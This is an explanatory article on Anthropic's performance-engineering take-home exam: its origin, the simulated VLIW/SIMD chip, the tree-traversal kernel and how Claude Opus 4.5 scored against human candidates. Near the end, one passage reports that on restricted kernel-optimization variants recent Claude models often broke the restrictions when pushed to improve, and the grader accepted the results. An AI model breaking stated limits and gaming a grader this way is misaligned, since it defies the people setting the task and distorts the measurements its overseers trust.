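# Claude Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's performance engineering take-home exam

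## What did Anthropic announce, and where did the exam come from?

Claude Opus 4.5 is a large language model, a program trained on text that can write prose and computer code. Anthropic, a San Francisco company, released it on 24 November 2025. The announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, reported the model's result on a take-home exam that Anthropic gives to applicants for performance engineering jobs. Applicants take this programming test on their own computers, and Anthropic also uses it as an internal benchmark for new models. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 "scored higher than any human candidate ever" within the exam's two-hour limit. According to a footnote, the score came from a method that runs several attempts by the model and selects among them.

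Most of the post covered price, safety and standard benchmarks. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) interpreted the release as an attempt to retake the lead in coding from Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both released within the previous week. On its page *Claude Opus 4.5*, the research group Epoch AI ranked the model second of the 148 it tracked at release and 65th of 248 by mid-2026.

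The exam result drew attention because it compared the model with job applicants who had taken the same test. On launch day Alex Albert, Anthropic's head of developer relations, told VentureBeat that the result was "kind of a sign, maybe, of what's to come", and added that models were further ahead in engineering than in other fields. VentureBeat's reporter described the exam as Anthropic's "most challenging internal engineering assessment". Anthropic made a smaller claim in its launch post, where it called this test for one kind of engineer "notoriously difficult".

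### What a performance engineer does

A performance engineer makes programs run faster on given hardware. At Anthropic that hardware is largely accelerators, chips that do the parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Anthropic uses graphics processors (GPUs), the best-known kind, as well as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. AI companies need very large numbers of these chips, so an engineer who halves the time a computation takes in effect doubles the number of chips available for it. Anthropic's *Performance Engineer* job posting lists a base salary of $350,000 to $850,000 a year.

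Much of the work concerns kernels. A kernel is a small program that does one computation on an accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices. A running model uses its kernels over and over, so a small speedup in one of them adds up. Anthropic's *TPU Kernel Engineer* posting, for a related job, lists designing and optimizing kernels as a significant part of the work, along with advising researchers on how a change to a model would affect its speed. The performance engineer's job is broader. Only one of the six sample projects in its posting is clearly the kind of work the exam tests. That project is writing GPU kernels that let models run on lower-precision numbers, which take less time to process. Most of the others involve many machines at once, such as building a distributed system that keeps working when parts of it fail, or diagnosing unexplained delays in a network.

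The exam scores a program by its cycle count, the number of clock ticks the chip needs to finish the task, so lower is better. On a real chip with a one-gigahertz clock (a billion ticks a second), a program that needs 2,000 cycles takes two millionths of a second. The exam's chip is simulated in Python, so the same code gets the same score on a slow laptop as on a fast one.

Claude Code, which also comes up often in the exam's history, is Anthropic's tool that lets a Claude model read, write and run code on its own. "Delegating" the exam to Claude means giving Claude Code the files and waiting for it to finish.

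### Two weeks of design

Nearly everything public about the exam's origin comes from Tristan Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance optimization team who designed every version. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume's January 2026 post on Anthropic's engineering blog, describes how the company came to need the exam and how successive Claude models beat it. According to Hume's personal website, Hume previously worked at the trading firm Jane Street and built a tool there that shows every function call a program makes, to the nanosecond. Because Hume designed the exam, the post's praise for it deserves some caution, but Hume is frank about its failures.

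In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train and launch Claude 3 Opus. It had secured new TPU and GPU clusters, a large Trainium cluster was on its way, and it was spending considerably more on accelerators than before, but it did not have enough performance engineers for that scale. Hume posted on Twitter asking people to email, and more promising candidates wrote in than the standard interviews could handle, since every interview takes up staff and candidates' time. Hume then spent two weeks designing a test to help screen candidates.

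Hume concedes that take-homes have a bad reputation because the problems are usually generic, engineers find them boring, and they filter poorly. Hume used one anyway because it gave candidates more time. Performance work tends to begin with understanding a system that somebody else wrote, and sometimes with building a tool to find out what the system is doing. An interviewer can hardly test either in a normal 50-minute interview, where someone watches and expects the candidate to narrate. Hume settled on a four-hour test that candidates took unobserved in their own editors. Most real tasks take longer, but a longer test would have asked too much of applicants.

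Candidates received a slow program for the simulated accelerator and had to make it faster. Hume wanted the task to be fun and to give a taste of the real job. Hume also looked for a problem with many separate improvements to find, because when a problem depends on a single insight, a good engineer who misses it looks the same as a bad one. The problem had to produce a wide spread of scores and be deep enough that even strong candidates would not finish everything. The task has nothing to do with neural networks, because Hume did not want to require narrow expertise. Most performance engineers at the time had never worked on deep learning, the kind of AI behind language models, and Hume thought that people with good fundamentals could learn the specifics on the job.

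Candidates could also use AI. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) tells applicants to complete take-homes without Claude unless the company indicates otherwise, but Hume allowed AI on this exam because engineers would have it on the job. This seemed safe, and was reasonable in early 2024, because AI was less able to solve longer problems completely, which would leave candidates room to show their own skills. The exam's later problems as a hiring test all arose because that stopped being true.

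### Did high scorers make good engineers?

More than 1,000 people have completed the exam since early 2024, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. By Hume's account, it helped the company hire most of its current performance engineering team, including people who brought the Trainium cluster into service and who shipped every model since Claude 3 Opus. Many candidates kept working past the four-hour limit because they were enjoying themselves, and the best of these submissions included miniature compilers, programs that generate the optimized code automatically.

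A model's high score on the exam would be weak evidence of engineering ability if the exam had no bearing on the job, however few humans could match the score. Hume offers two pieces of evidence that the exam picked out the right people. One applicant from the Twitter batch, who scored substantially higher than everybody else, started in early February 2024, began optimizing kernels at once, and found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. The bug was in the arithmetic that locates an element inside a tensor, a large array of numbers. The positions had grown too big for a 32-bit integer, which can take only about 4.3 billion different values. Hume also reports that several of the team's highest performers came straight from undergraduate study with little on their résumés to recommend them, and that Anthropic felt able to hire them because of their performance on the exam.

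These are good anecdotes, and the bug is a convincing detail because a person with the exam's skills should be able to work around that sort of low-level fault. But the anecdotes cover only a handful of people whom Anthropic chose to hire, and they come from Hume, who wrote the exam. Hume gives no figure for how the other hires' scores compared with their later work. Nobody can make that comparison for the applicants Anthropic turned away, some of whom may have been excellent. Hume also writes that the exam "helped" with hiring, which suggests that these engineers passed other stages too, any of which might have helped Anthropic choose well.

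Psychologists who study hiring usually measure how well a test predicts job performance by computing the correlation between people's test scores and ratings of their work. The correlation is 0 if the test is useless and 1 if it ranks people perfectly. If a company hires only high scorers, the people it can rate all have similar scores, and the correlation among them is lower than it would be across all applicants. This problem, called range restriction, matters a great deal for an exam like Anthropic's. Researchers correct for it with a formula that compares the spread of scores among applicants with the spread among employees.

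Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argued that the field had been overcorrecting for decades. The usual correction factors came from studies that tested applicants and followed up those who were hired, where the restriction can be severe. Researchers applied the same factors to studies that tested people already in the job, which made up about 80% of the total and where the restriction is usually slight. With the correction fixed, the estimated correlation with job performance for work sample tests, in which applicants do a piece of the job, fell from .54 to .33. Anthropic's exam is roughly a test of that kind. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in job performance associated with test scores, which is about 11% for the new figure, compared with 29% for the older one.

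Even after the revision, work samples rank near the top of the list, above general intelligence tests and well above years of experience. In Sackett and colleagues' ranking, tests built around a particular job tend to do better than general measures of ability or personality. By this standard, Hume's instinct to copy the work was sound. Results also vary between workplaces, and an exam that a specialist designed carefully for one team could well do better than the average of .33. Sackett and colleagues think that work samples generally do not suit entry-level hiring where people learn the skills after they start, but Hume credits the exam with finding strong engineers among new graduates. That may be because the task required no special knowledge.

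Anthropic has over 1,000 applicants' scores and presumably has performance reviews for the dozens it hired, which is most of what it would need to study how well the exam predicts job performance. Hume's post contains no such analysis. The exam probably measured something real about performance engineers, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much. Such a study would also only be evidence about people. A person who can optimize an unfamiliar program in four hours may well be good at debugging and system design too, and the exam relied on that. A language model's abilities need not go together in the same way.

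### Claude catches up, and version 2

Claude models had beaten another of Hume's questions before they beat the exam. In 2023 Anthropic's live interviews relied on common programming tasks, which early Claude models could solve easily because they had so much knowledge of them. Hume wrote a replacement based on a real but niche problem from work that required more problem-solving than knowledge. Claude 3 Opus beat the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the second. Anthropic still uses the question because AI can solve its other live questions too.

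The models approached human performance more gradually on the take-home. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better to delegate the whole exam to Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The typical applicant was producing slower code than the model did alone, even though candidates were allowed to use AI. Hume then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which produced a more optimized solution than almost all the humans had within the four-hour limit.

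It is unclear how many humans "almost all" covers. Hume also writes in the same post that Opus 4 outperformed "most human applicants", and Anthropic (2026) likewise writes in the README published with the exam's code that it beat "most humans". Neither gives a distribution of scores. The very best applicants were clearly still ahead, so the exam could still identify them. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic keeps rewriting its hiring test because Claude keeps beating the applicants* is accurate enough, but the article's claim that each new version of Claude made the previous test obsolete is a little too strong for Opus 4. The exam had stopped working for average applicants, because someone who submitted Claude's code untouched would now have outscored most of the people who did the work themselves.

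The fix was simple because the problem had much more depth than anyone could explore in four hours. Hume used Claude Opus 4 to find the point where it began to struggle and made that the new starting point. Version 1 had started candidates with a deliberately slow program. According to Anthropic, version 2 started them with code that already ran in 18,532 cycles, 7.97 times faster than the slow baseline in the published files (roughly 148,000 cycles, by that ratio). Candidates no longer got credit for the first eightfold improvement, which Claude could now produce for anyone.

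Hume also cleaned up the starter code and added features to the simulated machine, to give strong candidates more to explore. Hume removed the option of splitting the work across several processor cores, because Claude had already solved that part and it slowed down each test run without revealing much about the candidate. Version 1 had contained a bug that candidates had to find before they could start on anything else, which tested whether they could build their own debugging tools. Version 2 put more weight on clever ideas for optimization, and less on debugging and the amount of code a person could write.

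The exam was cut from four hours to two mainly to make it easier to schedule, and AI had little to do with the change. Hume had chosen four hours because candidates said they wanted enough time to recover if they lost an hour to a bug or a misunderstanding. But people had trouble finding four free hours, which added several weeks to the hiring process, and two hours fit into a weekend much more easily. The two-hour limit in the November 2025 launch claim is version 2's, so the human record that Claude Opus 4.5 beat presumably covers only the people who took that version in the few months after Opus 4, a fraction of the roughly 1,000 who have taken the exam in any form.

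Version 2 worked well for those months. Then Hume gave the exam to a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and watched it work for two hours.

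## What does the exam ask a candidate to do?

The candidate has to speed up a kernel that is correct but very slow. Anthropic made the task public in January 2026, and the published files contain this kernel and the Python simulator.

Candidates write Python code that runs once and produces a list of instructions for the simulated chip. The simulator executes the instructions and counts the cycles; the Python's own running time isn't measured. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge*, a walkthrough by someone who tried the published version, compares the candidate's job to that of an optimizing compiler.

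The program must give the right answers for any random numbers the test supplies, but the size of the problem is fixed. *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, the rules page for the investment firm Paradigm's public leaderboard, lists a tree of height 10, 16 rounds and 256 inputs. A candidate can tailor the program to these sizes, and most of the good tricks depend on doing so.

### The simulated chip

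Hume gave the chip features like those of Google's TPUs. Its main memory holds all the data at the start, but the arithmetic units can work only on data in the scratchpad, a small, fast store with room for 1,536 32-bit numbers. An ordinary processor automatically keeps copies of recently used data in fast memory, but on this chip the program has to copy each number into the scratchpad, choose where to put it, and choose when to overwrite it. Space is limited, because the current values and positions of the 256 inputs alone take up 512 of the 1,536 places.

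With SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), one instruction does the same thing to several numbers at once. Here a vector is a row of eight neighbouring numbers in the scratchpad, and adding two vectors takes one operation instead of eight. The 256 inputs make 32 vectors.

VLIW stands for "very long instruction word". Each instruction is a bundle of operations for several different units, which all work in the same cycle. The simulator limits how many operations of each kind fit into a bundle:

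| Unit | Slots per cycle | What one operation does |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar arithmetic | 12 | one calculation on single numbers |
| Vector arithmetic | 6 | the same calculation on eight numbers at once |
| Load | 2 | copies one number, or eight neighbouring ones, from main memory to the scratchpad |
| Store | 2 | copies one number, or eight neighbouring ones, back to main memory |
| Flow | 1 | jumps to another part of the program, or selects between two values |

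A full bundle holds 23 operations. trirpi, an engineer who works on AI kernels, worked out that the chip can do 60 calculations per cycle (12 + 6 × 8), since each vector operation covers eight numbers. Whoever writes a program for a VLIW chip has to find the operations that can run side by side, which an ordinary processor does with dedicated circuits. Any slot the program does not fill is wasted. All units read their inputs at the start of a cycle and deliver their results at the end, so an operation cannot use the result of another operation in the same bundle. To compute (a + b) × c, a program has to put the addition in one bundle and the multiplication in a later one.

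Real TPUs share these features on a larger scale. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026), a study of defects in Google's TPU compiler, describes how the compiler turns programs into VLIW bundles and manages a fast on-chip scratchpad. A TPU vector register holds 8 × 128 values, while the exam's vectors hold eight. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that VLIW works well for these chips, and that the instructions have grown by more than half since the second generation because there is more parallel hardware to control.

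Candidates can watch the simulated chip in Perfetto, a trace viewer that runs in the browser. It draws every instruction on a timeline, where idle units show up as gaps, and reloads when the program changes. According to Hume, Anthropic's engineers have similar tools for Trainium.

### One step down the tree

The kernel moves the 256 inputs down a binary tree, in which each node has two children below it. The root is level 0 and the lowest nodes are on level 10. Each level has twice as many nodes as the one above, which makes 2,047 in all. Every node contains a random number. Every input also has a random number, its value, and all the inputs start at the root. In each of the 16 rounds, every input takes one step:

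```
node  = tree[position]
value = hash(value XOR node)
if value is even:  position = 2 × position + 1     (go left)
else:              position = 2 × position + 2     (go right)
if position > 2046:  position = 0                  (back to the root)
```

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The hash scrambles the result in six stages of additions, XORs and bit shifts, so the inputs scatter unpredictably over the tree. An input cannot start its next step until its hash is finished, because the hash determines which node comes next. The 256 inputs never affect one another, so a fast program works on many of them at the same time.

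Hume took the idea from a classic optimization problem in machine learning, which is to run many examples through a decision tree using SIMD and no jumps in the code. A decision tree is an older kind of model that reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Only a few candidates had seen the problem before.

The paths are random, but all 256 inputs are on the same level in any given round, starting on level 0 in round 1 and reaching level 10 in round 11. The next step always leads past the last node, so the inputs return to the root together and spend rounds 12 to 16 on levels 0 to 4. The program therefore visits the top five levels twice and the other six once. Because the programmer knows in advance when the inputs will pass the last node, the program never needs to check for it.

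The starter kernel ignores all of this. *KernelBuilder*, a documentation page that reproduces its code, shows that it handles one input at a time and puts one operation in each bundle. A step takes 36 cycles:

- 6 to fetch the input's position, its value and the node,
- 1 for the XOR,
- 18 for the hash,
- 5 to choose the next node,
- 2 to check for the end of the tree,
- 4 to write the position and value back to main memory.

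The 4,096 steps (256 × 16) take 147,456 cycles. Setting up constants and similar housekeeping takes another 278 cycles, which gives the published starting point of 147,734.

Candidates who took version 2 started at 18,532 cycles, or about four and a half per step. The first improvements are fairly mechanical. *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment* (2026), a programmer's account of four days with the puzzle, reports that switching to vectors cut the count to 25,165 cycles and packing independent operations into shared bundles cut it to 15,438. These two textbook techniques were enough to beat version 2's starting code. Another easy gain comes from keeping values and positions in the scratchpad for all 16 rounds. The starter kernel makes 8,192 separate stores, but 32 vector stores at the end are enough to return the final values.

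### The floor at 2,048 cycles

The tree is harder to deal with. A single load can copy eight numbers into a vector if they are adjacent in main memory, but eight inputs are usually at eight unrelated nodes. Many chips have an instruction, called a gather, that loads from scattered addresses, but this one does not. Baidya explains in *Anthropic's Kernel Optimization Challenge, Part 1* that the program has to load the eight numbers separately, which takes four cycles at two loads per cycle.

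Each of the 32 vectors needs a gather in each of the 16 rounds, which makes 512 gathers and 4,096 loads. At two loads per cycle, the loads take at least 2,048 cycles, however well the program uses the other units. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) describes a solution whose first version fetched every node this way and finished in 2,107 cycles, 59 more than that minimum.

The whole tree does not fit in the scratchpad, because the tree has 2,047 nodes and the scratchpad has 1,536 places. Even a smaller tree would not help much. The load unit can fetch from an address that the program has just calculated, but the arithmetic units can only use scratchpad places that were named when the program was written, before anybody knew where the inputs would go.

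Hume writes that most people who take the exam conclude they cannot get past the limit set by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can load data from memory. The arithmetic above is correct, but it assumes that every input has to fetch its node in every round.

### Selecting instead of fetching

In round 1 all 256 inputs need the same number, the one at the root, so the program can load it once and copy it into all eight places of a vector instead of fetching it separately for each input. In round 2 each input is at node 1 or node 2. The program can keep both nodes' numbers in the scratchpad and use a select, which takes a yes-or-no condition and two values and returns one of the values depending on the condition. A vector select does this for eight inputs at once, giving node 1's number to the inputs that went left and node 2's to the others.

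On level 2 there are four candidates, nodes 3 to 6. One select chooses between 3 and 4, another between 5 and 6, and one more chooses between the two results. The input's last two turns decide all three. Level 3 has eight nodes and takes seven selects, and level 4 has sixteen and takes fifteen. Every level removes 64 gathers, because the 32 vectors visit it twice, but the number of selects roughly doubles each time:

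| Levels that use selection | Gathers left | Loads left | Minimum cycles for loads | Vector selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 512 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 0 | 448 | 3,584 | 1,792 | 0 |
| 0–1 | 384 | 3,072 | 1,536 | 64 |
| 0–2 | 320 | 2,560 | 1,280 | 256 |
| 0–3 | 256 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 704 |
| 0–4 | 192 | 1,536 | 768 | 1,664 |

Using selection on the top four levels lowers the minimum set by the loads from 2,048 cycles to 1,024. These figures leave out the loads for inputs, constants and the nodes kept in the scratchpad, so real programs need slightly more.

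Using selection for every vector on level 4 would bring the total to 1,664 selects. These would take 1,664 cycles, because only the flow unit can perform a select and it has one slot per cycle. A program can instead use selection for some of the level 4 vectors and fetch for the rest. According to *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, a compiler enthusiast's analysis of the task, replacing more than 280 of the 512 gathers is worthwhile. With 280 replaced, the loads for the remaining 232 take only 928 cycles. But 24 of the replaced gathers are on level 4 and need fifteen selects each, which brings the total to 1,064 selects and makes the flow unit the bottleneck.

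Arithmetic can replace some selects. To choose between the numbers A and B, a program can compute bit × (B − A) + A, which gives A when the bit is 0 and B when it is 1. The chip can multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction, so this takes one vector operation if the program has already computed B − A. *Optimizing a Kernel from 147,734 to 2,333 Cycles* (2026), a beginner's account of the exam, uses this method on level 1. When A and B are the results of earlier selects, they differ from input to input, so the subtraction takes a second operation.

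### Making room in the arithmetic units

The arithmetic units have little spare capacity for this. The hash takes 18 operations as written, but three of its six stages have the form (a + constant) + (a shifted left by some number of bits). Shifting left by 3 bits multiplies a number by 8, so a stage with that shift equals 9a + constant, which the multiply-and-add instruction computes in one operation instead of three. Using that instruction for all three stages reduces the hash to 12 operations. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* adds one for the XOR and three for finding the next node, for a total of 16 per step. The 4,096 steps therefore take 65,536 operations, or about 1,092 cycles at 60 operations per cycle.

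This floor can be lowered too, like the one at 2,048. Removing one operation from every step saves about 68 cycles, and a little algebra makes it possible to remove more. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* merges the third and fourth stages of the hash. The third stage turns x into 33x plus a constant, and the fourth uses that result twice, once with a constant added and once shifted left by 9 bits. Both of these are also a multiple of x plus a constant, so the program can compute them directly from x in parallel and then XOR them. The two stages now take three operations instead of four and finish a cycle sooner.

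The same walkthrough also saves an operation between rounds. The hash ends with an XOR against a fixed constant, and the next round begins with an XOR against the node's number. The order of XORs doesn't matter, so the program can combine the constant with the node's number in advance if it keeps that node in the scratchpad. Because the constant is odd, leaving it out of the hash swaps even and odd results, so the program has to swap left and right to compensate.

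Savings of this kind make a total below 1,000 cycles possible, as *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* says. The candidate has to recognize that each floor applies to only one method and work out which assumption it depends on.

### Why choosing and scheduling go together

So far the calculation has only compared totals. To reach its floor, a program must keep the busiest unit working in every cycle, and that depends on the schedule, which assigns each operation to a cycle.

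Processing a single vector leaves most of the chip's slots empty. Even with the shortened hash, each step takes about 16 cycles: four to gather the nodes, one for the XOR, nine for the hash and two to find the next position. Sixteen steps take roughly 256 cycles, so running the 32 vectors one after another would take more than 8,000. The program has to interleave them, gathering nodes for some while hashing others.

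If all the vectors move down the tree together, however, they need the same units at the same time. With selection on the top four levels, no vector fetches a node in the first four rounds, so the load slots go unused. From round 5 to round 11, every vector needs a gather in every round, and the arithmetic units have to wait for the loads because the earlier unused slots can't be saved for later.

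*I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* shows the size of this drawback. It describes writing a small compiler that packed operations into bundles automatically, then adding selection one level at a time. Each level lowers the minimum time set by the loads by 256 cycles, but the actual savings were 247 cycles for level 0, 138 for level 1, 67 for level 2 and 35 for level 3. By level 2, the load unit was idle for roughly 300 cycles in total, partly because the program was using only the six vector units at that stage, which need at least 1,365 cycles by the same count of 16 operations. The version with level 3 did not run at all, because all the vectors reached their selects together and the intermediate results needed at least 1,900 places in a scratchpad that has 1,536.

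The author solved this by reordering the operations given to the compiler, without changing any calculation. The compiler now received all 16 rounds of one vector, then all 16 of the next, instead of receiving the operations round by round. Some vectors then ran ahead of others, so they no longer needed the same units at once, and the program fitted into the scratchpad and finished in 1,548 cycles instead of 1,620. The author calls this a fairly lucky coincidence. A larger gain came from having the twelve scalar units do some of the vector work, one number at a time, which cut the count from 1,498 cycles to 1,240.

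In *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment*, the breakthrough was the opposite change, from vector-by-vector to round-by-round order, which cut the program from 15,438 cycles to 5,870. The two results are compatible because the compilers were different. The compiler in *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment* packed operations strictly in the order it received them, so it needed independent operations close together in the list. The compiler in *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* could choose ready operations from anywhere in the program, so the order mostly determined which vectors went first.

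The choice between fetching and selecting also depends on the schedule. A gather adds little time if the load slots are free at that moment, and so does a select if the flow slot is free. The best program may therefore fetch a level 4 node for one vector and select it for another. As *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* explains, a candidate can balance the total numbers of arithmetic, load and flow operations fairly easily, but every one of roughly 1,000 cycles needs the right mix of them. The candidate has to work out the instructions and the schedule together, because the instructions limit which schedules are possible and the time each instruction adds depends on the schedule. Both also depend on the space left in the scratchpad.

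Compiler researchers divide this problem into instruction selection (which operations to use), scheduling (when to run them) and register allocation (where to keep the results). *Survey on Instruction Selection* (2013) describes the three as interconnected, with often counter-intuitive effects on the final code. Two selections that both count as optimal on their own can lead to programs of very different quality. *Survey on Combinatorial Register Allocation and Instruction Scheduling* (2014) calls solving all three together a grand challenge for methods that search for the best possible code. The exam is a small case of this problem, but the number of possible programs is still enormous.

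### The skills that help

A candidate begins by reading the simulator's code, because the comments only outline the chip and refer the reader to the code for everything else. After that, the work is mostly counting how many operations of each kind the program needs and how many slots there are, and working out which unit runs out first. A candidate who can do this on paper knows what to work on before writing any code.

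Specialist knowledge helps less than one might expect. *Optimizing a Kernel from 147,734 to 2,333 Cycles* is by a beginner who had never optimized a kernel and did not know what SIMD or VLIW meant. Learning from a language model, the beginner found selection for the top three levels, the shortened hash and the fixed return to the root. This fits Hume's aim of testing fundamentals, but it also shows how much of the task a candidate could learn from an AI model. The program still took 2,333 cycles, although its loads needed only about 1,280, so most of the remaining gains would have come from better scheduling.

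Selection fits less neatly with Hume's wish to avoid problems that depend on a single insight. A candidate who never thinks of it cannot get below 2,048 cycles, however good the rest of the program is. But the first step is easy, since many people will notice that all the inputs start at the same node, and using that fact alone can save up to 256 cycles. Each level after that is a smaller step and a separate chance to show skill.

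Strong candidates also need to be good at building tools. The finished program in *Optimizing Anthropic's VLIW SIMD Assignment* contains about 11,000 operations, far too many to arrange by hand, so the best submissions to Anthropic included miniature compilers. But a clever scheduler can't replace better ideas about the computation. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026), a paper on AI agents that used the task as a test problem, reproduces notes carried from one session to the next. Under the heading "Do not repeat", the notes list adjusting only the scheduler's priorities.

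Towards the end, the work becomes a search. The simulator returns an exact cycle count for every attempt, so a person or a program can try one variant after another and keep the best. The two-hour limit therefore also restricts how many variants a candidate can try.

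## How did Claude Opus 4.5 reach its score?

Claude Opus 4.5 achieved two notable results on the two-hour exam, in different setups. It tied with the best human in a single Claude Code session, with one hint from Hume. It beat that human by about 12% in an internal harness, which is software that runs a model's attempts and handles the results. The launch claim is based on the harness result.

### The session in Claude Code

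Hume gave the pre-release model the exam and watched its program get gradually faster. Claude fixed the first bottlenecks, applied all the common small optimizations, and reached the passing score in under an hour. It then stopped because, like most human candidates, it concluded that memory bandwidth made further progress impossible.

Hume does not give the cycle count at that point, but the description fits the 2,048-cycle minimum for programs that fetch a tree node for every input in every round. If that was the bottleneck, Claude had passed with a program that took at least 2,048 cycles, so an applicant could pass without reducing the number of fetches. Anthropic has not published the passing score.

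Hume then told Claude what cycle count was possible. Claude thought for a while and found the trick, which Hume describes only as exploiting the structure of the problem. It then debugged and tuned the program and added more optimizations. After two hours, its score matched the best human score within the time limit. Hume's published scores include a "casual" Claude Code session at 1,790 cycles, which approximately matched the best two-hour human score. This is probably the same session, though Hume does not say so.

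The hint contained no technique, as far as Hume reports, but it helped a lot. Someone who believes in the floor has no reason to keep looking for improvements, and a target below 2,048 proves that one of the few assumptions behind the floor is wrong. Claude had already stopped with about an hour left, so without the hint it might well have submitted a program that still fetched every node. The session is good evidence that Claude could find and build the trick once it knew that something better existed, but much weaker evidence that it would have looked for one without the hint.

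### Many attempts instead of one

A single session is also a noisy measurement, because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model with the same files will write a different program each time. Hume therefore tried Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's internal test-time compute harness "for more rigor". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a problem, rather than during training.

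Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes two ways to use more test-time compute. In the serial method, the model reasons through more steps before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of reasoning, so each doubling added about the same number of points. In the parallel method, the model makes several independent attempts and a selection method picks one.

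The exam result used the parallel kind, as Anthropic disclosed in the launch post's footnote without giving further detail. On this exam, the simplest version would work like this:

1. The harness starts several copies of the model with the same files and instructions.
2. Each copy works alone, running its program on the simulator and revising it.
3. When the time is up, the harness collects the programs and throws out any that give wrong answers.
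4. It compares the cycle counts of the rest and keeps the fastest program.

Choosing among the answers is usually the hard part. When a model answers a science question ten times, the harness has no answer key to show which answer is right. Anthropic describes taking a majority vote, using a second copy of the model to check the work, or training a separate model to score the answers. With a scoring model and computing power equivalent to 256 attempts per question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

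Choosing among attempts is a little easier for software bugs, because tests can eliminate some of the bad ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5's result on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs, R&D World reports that Anthropic discarded the fixes that broke visible tests and had an internal scoring model choose among the rest. This gave a score of 82%, compared with the 77.2% that Anthropic reported without the extra computing power. Choosing is easier still on the exam, because the simulator gives an exact cycle count for every program, so a harness can pick the correct program with the fewest cycles without any judgement.

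Selecting the best of several tries raises the score even if no single try gets better. Suppose one try has a 20% chance of beating the human record. The chance that ten independent tries all fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 89%. With twenty tries, it is about 99%. If each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

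The more tries there are, the further the best score tends to be from the typical one. If each try were equally likely to land anywhere between 1,600 and 2,000 cycles, the average would be 1,800, but the best of ten would average about 1,636. All of these figures are illustrative. Anthropic has not published how many tries it ran, how much they varied or what they cost.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent, but copies of one model are not fully independent, because they share the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. If every copy accepts the floor at 2,048 cycles, then p is zero and a thousand tries are no better than one. But if one copy in ten questions the floor and gets past it, ten tries have a 65% chance of producing at least one program that beats the floor. A harness can therefore find a rare insight fairly reliably, and may have helped Claude get past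 the floor as Hume's hint did in the single session.

It is less obvious that Anthropic should run several tries rather than one long one. *Does Thinking More Always Help?* (2025) found that longer reasoning can make a model's answers more varied without improving the reasoning, and that taking a majority vote across several independent lines of reasoning works better for the same total amount of reasoning. But the models in that study reason and then answer. On the exam, Claude gets a new cycle count after every change and can undo whatever made the program slower, so a long session is more useful. Hume found that scores in the harness kept improving with time.

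Anthropic's harness may also do more than pick the best program at the end. For example, it might use an evolutionary method, which keeps a collection of programs, asks a model to modify some of them, and repeats the process with the results. *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve* describes an outsider's attempt to use this method with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The attempt reached 2,160 cycles after 15 rounds, which took about 30 minutes and cost $3. Another 30 rounds over two more hours barely improved the program, and the whole run cost $9. This shows that a simple harness can be cheap, but it is little evidence of what Anthropic spent, because the experiment was small and used a different model.

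The exam's harness may also have kept asking the model to improve its solution, though whether it did is unknown. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model's capabilities and safety, describes a similar kernel optimization task in which the software repeatedly encouraged the model to consider whether it could do anything else. Anthropic reported the best of several samples. Such encouragement would have been useful at the point where Claude stopped in Hume's session. But on variants of the task that restricted which optimizations were allowed, it often led recent Claude models to break the restrictions, and the grader accepted the results. Anthropic dropped those variants because the scores partly measured willingness to violate instructions.

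### The published cycle counts

Hume published six model scores in January 2026. According to Anthropic's README, all six models started from version 2's starting code, which runs in 18,532 cycles. The last column compares each score with 1,790 cycles, which is also roughly the best human score in two hours.

| Cycles | Model | Setup | Time | Compared with 1,790 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | harness | many hours | 21% more |
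| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | casual Claude Code session | not stated, probably 2 hours | – |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | harness | 2 hours | 12% fewer |
| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | test-time compute | many more than 2 hours | 14% fewer |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | harness | 11.5 hours | 17% fewer |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | improved harness | many hours | 24% fewer |

The launch post gave no cycle counts, but the score of 1,579 is consistent with its claim. In a two-hour run in the harness, Claude produced a program that needed 211 fewer cycles than the best human's. Claude's program was 11.7 times faster than the starting code, and the human's was about 10.4 times faster. Claude's lead is clear but not huge, and the human figure is approximate. Hume does not say how much the result would vary if Anthropic repeated the run.

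More time improved Claude Opus 4.5's score, with diminishing returns. Another nine and a half hours in the harness cut it by 6%, from 1,579 cycles to 1,487. After the launch, Anthropic improved the harness "in a generic way", by which Hume presumably means that the changes were not specific to this exam. The score then fell by another 8%, to 1,363 cycles. Some of that improvement could have come from a longer run, because Hume gives the time only as "many hours".

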